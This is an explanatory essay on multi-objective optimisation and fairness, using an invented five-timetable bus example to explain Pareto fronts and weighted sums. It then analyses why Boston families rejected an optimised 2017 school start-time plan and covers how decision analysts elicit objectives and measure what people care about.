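# Optimising for many objectives and reaching trade-offs that the people affected accept as fair

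## What multi-objective optimisation does and where fairness enters

Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics for choices judged by several measures, when doing better on one usually means doing worse on another. Engineers use it to design structures, and delivery firms use it to assign couriers. Public bodies and researchers also apply it to decisions that affect people who had no part in writing the formula, such as when each school opens, which patient gets the first offer of a donated organ, and where an electoral boundary runs. A computer searches a very large number of plans, scores them, and returns either a single best plan or a set of good compromises.

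A computer can establish that a plan wastes nothing and, if somebody has written down a rule of fairness, check the plan against it. Neither result settles whether the affected people, meaning those who live with the plan whether or not they helped to choose it, will regard it as fair. An invented town with five bus timetables shows how a plan can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Decision variables and objectives

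The town council wants a new timetable. Its planners have narrowed the choice to four candidates and the current timetable. They have scored all five on yearly cost, average journey time and the longest journey any regular passenger makes, with lower scores being better on all three.

| Timetable | Yearly cost (£ million) | Average journey (minutes) | Longest journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
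| Budget | 4.0 | 40 | 80 |
| Express | 5.0 | 20 | 100 |
| Village | 6.0 | 30 | 60 |
| Middle | 5.2 | 32 | 84 |
| Current | 5.4 | 24 | 100 |

The decision variables are what the planners can set, such as each bus's route and departure time. The objectives are the table's three columns. An option is one complete setting of the decision variables, together with its score on every objective, so each row represents one option.

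When people complain that a problem has "too many variables", they usually mean that it involves both many decisions and many objectives, which cause different difficulties. Forty departures, each with three possible times, already give 3⁴⁰ timetables, about 12 billion billion, which makes the search hard for a computer. Specialists use "large-scale" for this kind of size. *An Evolutionary Algorithm with Probabilistic Annealing for Large-scale Sparse Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) identifies the heavy computation needed to evaluate candidates as the obstacle. Adding a fourth objective, such as the number of times a passenger has to change buses, would not add any timetables to the search, but it would give the councillors another trade-off to disagree about.

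Even specialists sometimes confuse decision variables with objectives. In *A regret-based incremental elicitation for multi-criteria force design*, a paper on choosing military investments for Australia, Mak-Hau, Cao and Yearwood (2021) define the two separately, but then describe the best solutions as those that no other solution beats on all "decision variables". They must mean objectives, because a change in a variable is only better or worse through its effect on the objectives. For example, we can't tell whether a bus at 8:10 is better than one at 8:20 until we work out how the change affects cost and journeys.

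### Dominance and the Pareto front

We can rule out the Current timetable straight away because Express costs £0.4 million a year less, its average journey is four minutes shorter, and its longest journey is the same. Express dominates Current, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An option that no other option dominates is called Pareto-optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and all such options together form the Pareto front. Many writers call these options "efficient" or "non-dominated" instead.

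Here the front has four members. Budget is the cheapest, Express has the shortest average journey, and Village's longest journey is shorter than any other option's, so nothing dominates any of them. Middle isn't the best on any measure, but it is also on the front because each option that might dominate it is worse on at least one: Budget on the average journey, Express and Current on the longest journey, and Village on cost.

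Working software produces dominated plans too. In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026) tested a chat interface to the system that assigns couriers at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. One request produced a plan with 10 minutes of pickup delay, although an earlier plan had only 4 minutes and matched it exactly on the other two objectives.

Pareto-optimality rules out dominated options but does not choose among the rest. As Wierzbicki (1998) wrote in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, "it tells us only which decisions to avoid". Some analysts deliberately stop there. *Constituency Optimisation Through Hamiltonian Representation Of Mandates (COTHROM)* (2026), a study of Irish election boundaries, traces the Pareto front but names no best map, on the ground that the law gives no basis for the particular formulas behind the scores. A council has to run one timetable,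 so it needs a way to choose one of the four options.

### The weighted sum

A common way is the weighted sum, which Ceyhan traces to a 1963 paper by Lotfi Zadeh. The planners first rescale each column so that the best figure among the five becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1. Cost runs from £4.0 million to £6.0 million, so Middle's £5.2 million becomes (5.2 − 4.0) / (6.0 − 4.0) = 0.6. They then multiply each scaled value by a weight and add:

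score = w₁ × cost + w₂ × average journey + w₃ × longest journey

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the lowest score is best. A weight has meaning only together with the range it applies to, so a weight of 0.5 on cost means 0.5 on this £2 million range.

| Timetable | Scaled cost | Scaled average | Scaled longest | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
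| Budget | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | **0.40** | 0.55 |
| Express | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Village | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 | **0.35** |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Current | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

With half the weight on cost, Budget wins. If the weights of cost and longest journey are swapped, Village wins, though it is the most expensive of the five timetables. The buses and the arithmetic are the same in both columns, and only the council's priorities differ. In Ceyhan's courier data, equal weights gave a plan with 368 minutes of delivery delay and a pickup duration of 476. Raising the weight on delivery delay to 0.8 cut the delay to 288 but raised the pickup duration to 633.

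The formula also lets a large enough gain on one objective make up for a loss on another, which *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls "fully compensatory". Budget has the slowest average journey in the table but wins the first contest because its low cost outweighs its slowness.

### Options that no weights can reach

Middle scored 0.60 both times, and it will score 0.60 under any weights, because its value is 0.6 on every objective and the weights add up to 1. Budget, Express and Village each have the values 0, 0.5 and 1 in a different order. Their three scores always add up to 1.5, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or less, and Middle can never win. This holds even with equal weights, when the other three tie at 0.5.

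The figures in pounds and minutes show the same thing. The average of Budget, Express and Village is £5.0 million, 30 minutes and 80 minutes, which is better than Middle on all three measures, but that average is not a timetable anyone can use. On a chart, Middle sits in a dent in the front, behind the flat surface that joins the other three. A weighted sum can only reach points on the outside of that surface, so it never selects Middle. Specialists call such options unsupported.

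Any option that optimises a weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, but this method can find every Pareto-optimal option only when the set of attainable scores is convex, meaning that its shape has no dents. Otherwise, the front has parts that no combination of weights recovers, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains. Das and Dennis (1997) had already discussed the drawbacks of weighted sums, which they called a standard technique, in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. Emmerich and Deutz (2024) give an extreme example in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, where the aim is to enclose the largest rectangular field with the least fencing. Every square is Pareto-optimal, but with equal weights the weighted sum finds none of them, because its value keeps falling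 without limit as the field grows.

This matters to a council because Middle is the only one of the five timetables that avoids coming worst or joint worst on any objective, so a divided town might settle on it as a compromise. Councillors who tried different sets of weights would never see it come first, and could easily conclude that it was a poor plan.

Two other methods do reach it. In the constraint method, which Ceyhan credits to Haimes and colleagues in 1971, the council optimises one objective and sets limits on the rest. Suppose it wants the cheapest timetable with an average journey of at most 35 minutes and a longest journey of at most 90. Budget fails on the average, Express and Current fail on the longest journey, and Middle costs less than Village, so the method selects Middle. The method also needs a way to break ties. If the council instead wanted to minimise the longest journey,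 with an average of at most 25 minutes, Express and Current would tie at 100, and the software might return Current even though Express dominates it. The usual fix is to add a very small multiple of the other objectives to the one being optimised.

The reference-point method starts from targets. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions*, argued that decision makers tend to think more in goals or desired levels than in utilities. Suppose the council aims for £5.0 million, 30 minutes and 80 minutes. In its simplest form, the method finds each timetable's largest shortfall from these targets, measured on the 0-to-1 scale, and chooses the timetable for which that shortfall is smallest. Middle misses each target by 0.1 and every other timetable misses one of them by 0.5, so the method chooses Middle. If the targets are easy to meet, the method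 looks for the option that beats them by the widest margin. Wierzbicki compares this to a perfect staff who keep improving a plan after it has met the boss's wishes. With the same small tie-break added, this is the only method in Emmerich and Deutz's comparison that always ends on the front and can also reach every point of it.

None of this makes Middle the right answer, because limits and targets are judgements about what matters, just as weights are, and the result can be as sensitive to them. If the limit on the longest journey is lowered from 90 minutes to 80, the constraint method returns Village, which costs an extra £0.8 million a year.

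### Efficient, fair and accepted

Even replacing Current with Express, which dominates it on all three objectives, could leave some passengers worse off, because an average doesn't show who gains and who loses. The average journey falls from 24 minutes to 20. That would happen if nine in ten passengers each saved six minutes and the remaining tenth each lost 14.

Pareto's test can apply directly to people, with one column for each person's welfare. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) defines an agreement as efficient if no feasible alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and states that efficient solutions "need not be fair at all". Suppose the council has ten hours of evening service to divide between two villages, and each village wants as many as it can get. Ten hours for one village and none for the other passes the test, since every hour moved to the second village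 is an hour lost to the first. Five hours each passes for the same reason.

A fair but inefficient allocation is just as easy to produce. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) points out that nobody envies anybody if everybody receives nothing. The council could treat the two villages equally by running no evening buses to either.

A computer can therefore work out from the scores whether a result is efficient. It can also work out whether the result meets a standard of distributive fairness, the fairness of who gets what, once somebody has chosen the standard. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for two such standards, where Uₛ is the welfare of group s. An egalitarian standard minimises the sum of the gaps between groups, Σ|Uₛ − Uₛ′|. A Rawlsian standard, named after the philosopher John Rawls, maximises the welfare of the worst-off group,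 min Uₛ. Suppose one plan gives the two villages four evening hours each, and a better-organised plan gives them five and nine. The egalitarian formula favours the first plan, although both villages would get more under the second. The Rawlsian formula favours the second.

The choice of standard can also change how much utility a decision-maker gives up for fairness. Gupta and colleagues studied lending decisions in a German credit dataset. A lender that set a separate threshold for each group could keep about 98 per cent of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian standard, but less than 75 per cent if it removed all egalitarian unfairness. Gupta and colleagues want the people concerned to see the whole front before anyone fixes a standard, and then to choose a policy together.

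Whether the people affected accept the result as fair is a third question, which the table cannot settle. The council could show that Village is efficient and that it does more than any other timetable for the passenger with the longest journey. Passengers on the main road, who have had a quick ride for years, might still call it unfair because they compare it with Current. Others might accept the timetable but object that the council chose the weights in private, which is a complaint about procedural fairness, the fairness of how a decision is made. Families in Boston rejected an optimised plan for school start times, and a proof that the plan was Pareto-optimal would not have answered either kind of complaint. A council also cannot learn what its passengers will accept from a chart of the Pareto front alone, so it would have to ask them.

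## Boston's school start times: an optimised plan that families rejected

Boston's school district surveyed parents and staff, held public meetings, and turned the results into objectives for a computer model. In December 2017 the district published the timetable it had chosen with the model's help, and about two weeks later, after protests across the city, it dropped it. The researchers, the protesters and outside commentators disagree about why.

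### A timetable from 1990

A school bus in Boston can serve two or three schools in one morning if the schools start at different times. In 1990 the district divided its schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and planned to rotate the groups every five years so that each got a turn at the better times. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the district never enforced the rotation and that most schools kept their 1990 times. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and built the model behind the optimised plan.

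By 2017 those times suited few people. About 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later because puberty shifts the body clock and keeps teenagers awake at night. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00, and in winter some walked home in the dark. Wealthier families also had better times. Bertsimas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and how late its elementary schools started. About 10 per cent of white students started before 8:00, compared with 30 per cent of black students, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*.

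The bus system made these problems hard to fix. Changing one school's start time affects which buses can reach the next school in time, and the district drew its routes by hand, so officials couldn't work out what a new timetable would cost. Transport already took more than a tenth of the district's budget of about $1 billion.

### The contest and the 50 buses

In spring 2017 the district held a contest with $15,000 in prize money for two programs, one to route the buses and one to set start times. The MIT team won both parts.

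Its routing program first assigns pupils to stops, links each school's stops into bus trips, and produces several alternative sets of trips for every school, some needing fewer buses and others giving shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that as many buses as possible can go on to serve another school. The cheapest set for a single school isn't always the cheapest for the city, because a bus that finishes a short trip early can start a second one. In tests on invented districts, having two sets per school to choose from instead of one cut the number of buses by about 20 per cent.

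In Boston, the program's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the hand-drawn routes. The district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, to keep the transition smooth, and still saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The researchers calculated that the district could manage with 450 buses if it also changed start times.

### What the district asked, and what it heard

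The district had begun consulting parents and staff in autumn 2016, before the contest. In an online and phone survey, it asked them to score every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, in quarter-hour steps, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). It received more than 10,000 responses. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite scored 0. They averaged the answers within each school, giving each parent twice the weight of each staff member, and then averaged the school scores, weighted by enrolment. This gave any timetable a single satisfaction score.

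Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but if every school started then, few buses could serve more than one school. Bertsimas and colleagues plotted satisfaction against fleet size and found that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Parents at the same school also disagreed. At Boston Renaissance, an elementary school that already started at 7:30, only 17 per cent of parents chose that time as their favourite, and the rest did not agree on another.

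The score also had weaknesses. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates, so the district knew least about the families who might find a bad time hardest to cope with. To stabilise the results where few parents had replied, the researchers added three imaginary parents to each school, with preferences equal to the average for all parents. The score for a school with few real replies therefore partly reflected what parents across the city wanted. The rescaling also hid how much start times mattered to each parent, because everyone's preferences ran from 0 to 1, whether they might lose a job over a 7:15 start or would only be annoyed by it.

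The district decided that average satisfaction wasn't a meaningful target, because every possible start time had supporters and critics at every school. It turned to broader goals, on which people at its meetings seemed to agree more. Its four main objectives were to have more high school students start after 8:00, have fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-education pupils, and lower transport costs, with the savings going to classrooms. It wanted to pursue all four equitably. The law professor Ellen Goodman recounts in the first part of an essay for The Regulatory Review that administrators told the School Committee these goals had taken priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

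### How the model set the times

The decision variables are the start times, one for each of 125 schools. Before the announcement, the district's operations chief said there were 1.8 octodecillion (1.8 × 10⁵⁷) possible arrangements, the number that 120 schools with three possible times each would give. That is too many to score one by one or to plan bus routes for individually.

Bertsimas and colleagues made the problem manageable by building every objective from two kinds of cost. One is a cost for each school at each time, c(S, t), where S is the school and t its start time. A high school gets a high cost at 7:30 and a low one at 8:30. The other is a cost for each pair of schools at each pair of times, c(S, t, S′, t′). An objective adds these up over the whole city:

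C = Σ c(S, t) + Σ c(S, t, S′, t′)

The model then combines the objectives in a weighted sum, with weights that the policymakers set.

Bus costs have to be estimated for pairs of schools, because the saving comes from one bus serving two schools. If a bus can drop pupils at one school and immediately begin a trip for another, that pair of trips scores −1, the best possible. The score rises in a straight line to 0 as the wait between trips grows to a set maximum. With a maximum of 40 minutes, for example, a 10-minute wait scores −0.75. The score is also 0 if the bus can't make the second trip in time. Adding up the scores for all the trips of two schools shows how well their start times fit together, without replanning the city's routes for every timetable. Optimising this measure alone tended to crowd start times into the middle of the morning, so the researchers added a term that rewards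 spreading them out.

Pairwise terms can also express equity. To keep the average scores of two groups of schools close, the model can penalise the squared difference between them. Expanding the square gives only terms that involve one or two schools.

The computer starts from some timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best start times for them while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. This doesn't guarantee the best possible timetable. In the researchers' tests, moving one school at a time worked nearly as well as moving many, provided they ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. By changing the weights and searching again, the team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district. They found that Boston could reduce both early high school starts and late elementary finishes with little or no loss on the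 other objectives, as measured in the model.

### Sixteen days in December

On 6 December 2017 the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, voted unanimously that future start times should optimise the district's chosen criteria. The district published each school's new time the next day.

The plan was a great improvement by those criteria. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74 per cent to 6, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33 per cent to 15. The researchers estimated that up to $18 million could go back into classrooms. But NBC Boston reported that 105 of the 125 schools would get new times. Seventeen schools, mostly elementary or K-8, would start at least two hours earlier, and some families faced a change from 9:30 to 7:15.

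The Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times* describes what the plan would have meant for particular families. The Mendell Elementary School in Roxbury would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and one father, an attorney whose wife also worked, expected his five-year-old to spend 11 hours a day at school. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One three-year-old there came to school with a walker, a feeding tube and a nurse, and already needed almost two hours to leave the house. The district had promised exceptions for schools like Henderson, and Henderson also teaches high school students, so its parents couldn't see which objective the change served. A weighted sum allows this because savings elsewhere can outweigh a loss at one school.

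Many high school students and their parents celebrated the plan online, and a mother of three at Henderson looked forward to having her children home earlier, but opponents were louder. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against it, and hundreds of parents packed a committee meeting on 13 December, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms". Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. One of them, Michelle Wu, said that no school should have to move by more than an hour from one year to the next, according to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

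Superintendent Tommy Chang first paused the plan and called ten public meetings. On 22 December he withdrew it, though the district kept the new bus routes. In a letter printed in full in Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he stood by the goals but conceded that the new times had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended. Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* notes that Chang had left the job six months later.

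### Did privileged families sink the plan?

Boston's case shows that consultation and a well-optimised plan do not guarantee acceptance. It can also count against explanations that fit the record badly. It can't show how much each cause contributed to the rejection, because families faced large changes, short notice, little explanation and early starts for small children all at once, and no comparable city tried the same plan with one of these removed.

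The researchers suspected that families with good start times had opposed the plan to keep them. Bertsimas later said that those who favoured the status quo had the most to lose. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab had co-signed a newspaper article against the plan, but had second thoughts after meeting the team. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that they showed him a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of them white, in a school system where white families make up about 15 per cent. The researchers' suspicion was reasonable, because the old timetable did favour richer neighbourhoods.

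The NAACP's Boston branch, the East Boston Ecumenical Community Council and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice all opposed the plan in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*. They supported later high school starts but objected that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80 per cent of Asian pupils, would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. They argued that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with fixed hours and can't easily pay for care after a school day that ends at 1:15. At one elementary school, after-school care already cost $325 a month per child, about 15 per cent of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

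The two sides also cited equity figures that seem to contradict each other. In The Regulatory Review essay *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, Goodman reports that about 54 per cent of students in every major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00 under the plan. Before the plan, the highest share in any group was 39 per cent, among white students. In *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times*, the parents' group QUEST read the district's analysis as showing that fewer students in every racial group would start in that hour. The most likely explanation is that Goodman counted all students and QUEST counted only the younger ones. High schools were moving into the popular hour and elementary schools were moving out of it, so a family's view of the plan could depend on the age of its children.

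The district and civil rights groups disagreed about what equity means. A district could distribute the unpopular times equally, distribute the disruption equally, or give the better times to those who need them most, and Goodman observes that officials never decided which they meant. In its analysis, the district emphasised that the changes fell evenly across racial groups. The civil rights groups replied that equal changes don't burden everyone equally. Privilege may explain some of the protest, but it doesn't explain these groups' objection.

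### Would a better consultation have saved it?

Goodman puts much of the blame on the process. The district held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, but it discussed goals in the abstract. Families couldn't try the model to see how changing the priorities would affect their own school. The contest rules didn't require a tool for this, so nobody built one. Ito similarly believes that people who understood the plan's purpose would have agreed that it was better overall.

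The survey partly supports this. The Boston Education Justice Alliance, a group of parents and students, complained in an article republished by the Boston Teachers Union that the district had asked about later high school starts but never about earlier elementary ones. Parents were in fact asked to rate a 7:15 start, but they weren't asked whether they would accept it for a six-year-old so that a teenager could start later, which was the trade-off in the plan.

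Ito's belief that families would have accepted the plan if they had understood it is harder to support. Many of the angry parents told reporters that they backed the high school changes but rejected their own school's new time, so they understood at least the plan's main purpose. The *Boston Globe* published a simulation that let readers vary the priorities, but only in 2018, after the withdrawal. Two of the researchers later gave San Francisco's school district an interactive tool, and the city changed its start times. But officials used the tool, so the result doesn't show what families would have done with it. Goodman allows that too many families might have found the plan unacceptable however well the district explained it.

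The Alliance objected to a lack of respect. It argued that the announcement came only a day after the vote, which proved that officials never intended to listen, and that the people affected had no say over what went into the algorithm. The first charge goes further than the evidence, since the district had spent a year consulting and withdrew the plan within weeks. But the order of events supports the complaint. The committee approved the objectives before families could see the timetable, and the district then offered them after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but no way to have an individual school's time reconsidered. A tool for exploring the model wouldn't have met that objection unless families could also change the outcome.

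### The limit that the plan left out

The simplest explanation for the rejection is that the plan changed some schools' start times too much. This fits both Chang's letter and Wu's demand for a one-hour limit. The model could easily have accounted for the size of the changes. The technical appendix by Bertsimas and colleagues lists limiting change among the objectives they explored with the district, and Ito notes that they could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases, such as schools finishing at 1:30.

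How the district wrote such an objective would have mattered. If the penalty for a change is its length, moving one school from 9:30 to 7:15, a change of 135 minutes, counts the same as moving nine schools by 15 minutes each. If the penalty is the square of the length, the single large move counts nine times as much as the nine small ones combined, so the search is much less likely to choose it. A firm limit is simpler still, because the researchers would only have to remove the forbidden times from each school's list.

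Any of these would have had drawbacks. If high schools no longer start at 7:30 and no school that starts at 9:30 may move earlier than 8:30, more schools start in the middle of the morning and each bus can serve fewer of them. Goodman adds that more stability would have meant less equity, because the old times were unequal. The researchers' paper gives no figure for either effect, so it isn't clear whether a one-hour limit would have required a few more buses or removed most of the plan's benefits.

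A limit on the size of the change would also not have covered everything that families wanted to protect. After the withdrawal, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee repeated their support for later high school starts in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times*. They asked the district to find times that did less harm to students' jobs, after-school activities and care of younger siblings, none of which was among the district's four main objectives.

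## Choosing the objectives and measuring what people care about

Decision analysts, who help people structure difficult choices, have a procedure called value-focused thinking for finding concerns such as students' jobs and the care of younger siblings before anyone runs a model. Ralph Keeney set it out in a 1992 book. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he complains that people usually start from the options in front of them and only then ask how to judge them, which "puts the cart of identifying alternatives before the horse of articulating values".

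### From a list of people to a list of measures

The planners begin by listing everyone the result will affect. For school start times, that means pupils, parents and teachers, but also bus drivers, after-school clubs and the shops that employ teenagers in the afternoon.

They then ask each of these people separately what they hope the decision will achieve, before showing them any options. Asking separately keeps the first speaker from setting the subject for everyone else. Most people need prompting. A chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* lists questions that help, such as what people would wish for if nothing stood in the way, what is wrong with the present arrangement, what would make an option especially bad, and what other people might want.

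Many of the answers will be means to something else. In the training slides *Objectives*, McInturff, Cochrane and colleagues (2025) tell analysts to keep asking "Why is that important?" until the answer is that it just is. A parent who asks for a 7:45 school start may want it because work begins at 8:15 and nobody else can look after the child. Once the planners know that, they can consider a breakfast club as well as an earlier start. Keeney's example is an agency that deals with carbon monoxide. It could aim to reduce emissions, the concentration in the air, people's exposure to the gas, or the harm to their health. If it aims to reduce the harm to health, it can consider methods that leave emissions unchanged as well as methods that cut them.

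Only the ends should go into the weighted sum. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Asset Management* illustrates this with a pipeline. Accidents matter because they kill people, damage the environment and cost money, so an operator that scores accidents alongside deaths, damage and costs counts the same harm twice. If a school district cares about the number of buses only because buses cost money, it makes the same mistake by giving transport costs a weight of 0.3 and the number of buses another 0.2, and it unintentionally gives money about half the total weight.

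Each end then needs a measure. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) say that measures should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. "Operational" means that planners can get the figures in practice. Cost has a natural measure, in pounds or dollars. For disruption to family life, planners might have to construct a scale, such as one from 0 for no change to 5 for a parent having to give up a job. Otherwise they can use a proxy, a related quantity that is easier to measure.

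Even a natural measure involves a value judgement. A safety agency that counts deaths treats the deaths of a ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old as equally bad. If it counts years of life lost instead, which in Keeney's example are 66 for the child and 6 for the eighty-year-old, preventing the child's death becomes eleven times as important.

### How much people leave out

All this depends on people being able to say what matters to them. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested that ability in three studies of business students. The students wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and marked the ones they had already thought of. The table gives the averages.

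| Decision | Students | Ticked as relevant | Already written down | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies the students missed more than half of their own objectives, and many of the ones they missed were important to them. In the second study, the students ranked their ten most important objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five per cent hadn't written down the objective they now ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. The students in the internship study were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it. They rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 out of 9 on average, and those they had missed at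 6.8.

The ratings suggest that the students didn't simply tick anything on the long list that sounded sensible. Bond and colleagues included an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9. But they didn't test whether a fuller list leads to a better decision, and their students were choosing for themselves, not for a city.

Their fourth case is closer to a public decision. Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of a new company, Seagate Software, and combined their answers into a list of 39 objectives. The executives agreed that the full list described what the company wanted, yet each had named only 14 of the 39 on average. Combining many people's lists therefore fills many of the gaps in any one person's list.

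People can also think of more objectives on their own when told that their list is incomplete. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked 295 students to list their objectives for an internship and then to try again. Those who simply reviewed their list added 0.55 objectives on average. Those who first read that people usually miss more than half of their objectives, and that the missing ones matter just as much, added 2.77. Those who read the same message and were also asked for at least nine more added 4.87. The researchers recommend that public agencies have every affected group make its own list in this way, then merge the lists and show each group what happened to its objectives.

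Software can suggest objectives too. Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, had GPT-4o Mini, a small language model, write objectives for six decisions that expert analysts had already studied. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median score was 6.25 for being understandable but only 2.75 for being complete. The lists often mixed means with ends, and the ones for evacuating a large building left out the danger to rescuers. Keeney thought the evacuation lists "better than most individuals could create", but not good enough for a proper analysis. Today's models are much stronger and might score higher, but somebody still has to ask the families in a particular town what they want.

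### Proxies for satisfaction

A district could try to avoid this work by making satisfaction the objective, as Boston's district did with a survey score it later dropped. Planners can't measure satisfaction as directly as cost or distance, so they have to use a proxy, such as survey answers, the number of complaints, or the share of teenagers who start school after 8:00.

Proxies can mislead people even when they don't use an optimiser. Keeney notes that people who draw up air pollution standards have usually concentrated on parts per million of each pollutant, although the public also cares about health, visibility and jobs. An optimiser makes this worse because it searches a huge number of plans for the best score, whether or not the real aim improves too. If the score is the number of high schools that start at 8:00 or later, moving a school from 7:55 to 8:00 adds one to the score, while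 moving another from 7:00 to 7:55 adds nothing, although its students would probably get far more extra sleep.

The planners could replace the cut-off with a gradual scale and check it against the real aim, for example by asking a sample of students how long they sleep before and after a timetable change. But they can only check the scale for timetables that schools have used. The model has to score thousands that nobody has tried, so it will always rely on some proxy.

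### Answers that depend on the question

People often put together their answer to an unfamiliar question on the spot, partly from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call the results constructed preferences.

Giving people examples of objectives can make them overlook others. In a 2010 experiment, Bond and colleagues gave some of their 158 prospective MBA students a blank page on which to list their objectives. Others got the same page with four examples at the top "to get you started": school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of the core marketing course. Students with the blank page later recognised, on average, 7.9 objectives they had missed. Those given examples recognised 10.8, probably because the examples kept them focused on reputation and teaching. A council that opens a consultation with "for example, cost and punctuality" could therefore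 hear a lot about both and mistake them for what people care about most.

A sensible precaution is to ask an open question first and show examples only afterwards. MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* describes Simon and Siebert's method, in which people write their own objectives before the software adds any. Planners can also ask the same question in two ways and treat an answer that changes as unsettled. But no wording is completely neutral. In the 2010 experiment, headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits" helped students write longer lists, but those students missed as many objectives as the ones given a blank page.

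### Losses weigh more than gains

People also judge an outcome by comparing it with what they already have, which economists call reference dependence. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) surveyed the public by telephone about what businesses may fairly do. One question described a photocopying shop whose employee earned $9 an hour, when similar shops had begun hiring for $7. If the owner cut the employee's pay to $7, 83 per cent of respondents called it unfair. Only 27 per cent called it unfair if the employee left and the owner paid $7 to a replacement, who would do the same job but would not have lost any pay.

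In another question, a hardware store raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 on the morning after a snowstorm. 82 per cent of respondents thought this unfair, according to McGraw Hill's *Ethical dilemmas*, which reprints results from the surveys for students. Yet most people accepted that a grocer could pass on a rise in wholesale prices. James Kwak's blog post on the surveys quotes the rule that the researchers drew from such answers, that nobody should "achieve a gain by simply imposing an equivalent loss on another". Many parents of young children in Boston could have said that the plan broke this rule.

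These surveys used invented businesses, and they don't measure how much more heavily people weigh losses than gains. An experiment with real goods gives a rough estimate. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of a group of students and let the whole group trade. The owners typically wanted about twice as much for a mug as the other students would pay.

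Planners can put this into the formula by counting each loss double. They can also use a squared penalty or a yearly cap on changes, either of which Boston could have added to its model. But a yearly cap still allows large changes in small steps. Three moves of 45 minutes would take a school from 9:30 to 7:15. Open Education Alberta describes a similar problem in environmental management, called the shifting baseline, in which people accept a damaged state as normal and then let it get worse. Measuring every change from one fixed year would prevent this.

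Measuring losses against a fixed year creates a different problem if that year's timetable was unfair, as Boston's was, because penalising losses then protects whoever had the best times. The size of a loss also doesn't show the reason for it, and the survey answers suggest that people care about the reason too.

### Exchanges that people refuse

A weighted sum assumes that enough of one thing can make up for a loss of another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an exchange a taboo trade-off when it sets something people hold sacred, such as a child's life, against something ordinary, such as money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock et al., 2000) describes an experiment in which people read about a hospital administrator who could either spend a million dollars on saving a sick boy or use the money for the hospital's other needs. They thought less of an administrator who saved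 the boy after long deliberation than of one who saved him at once. When the administrator had to choose between two sick boys, both sides of the exchange were sacred, and people approved of taking time to decide.

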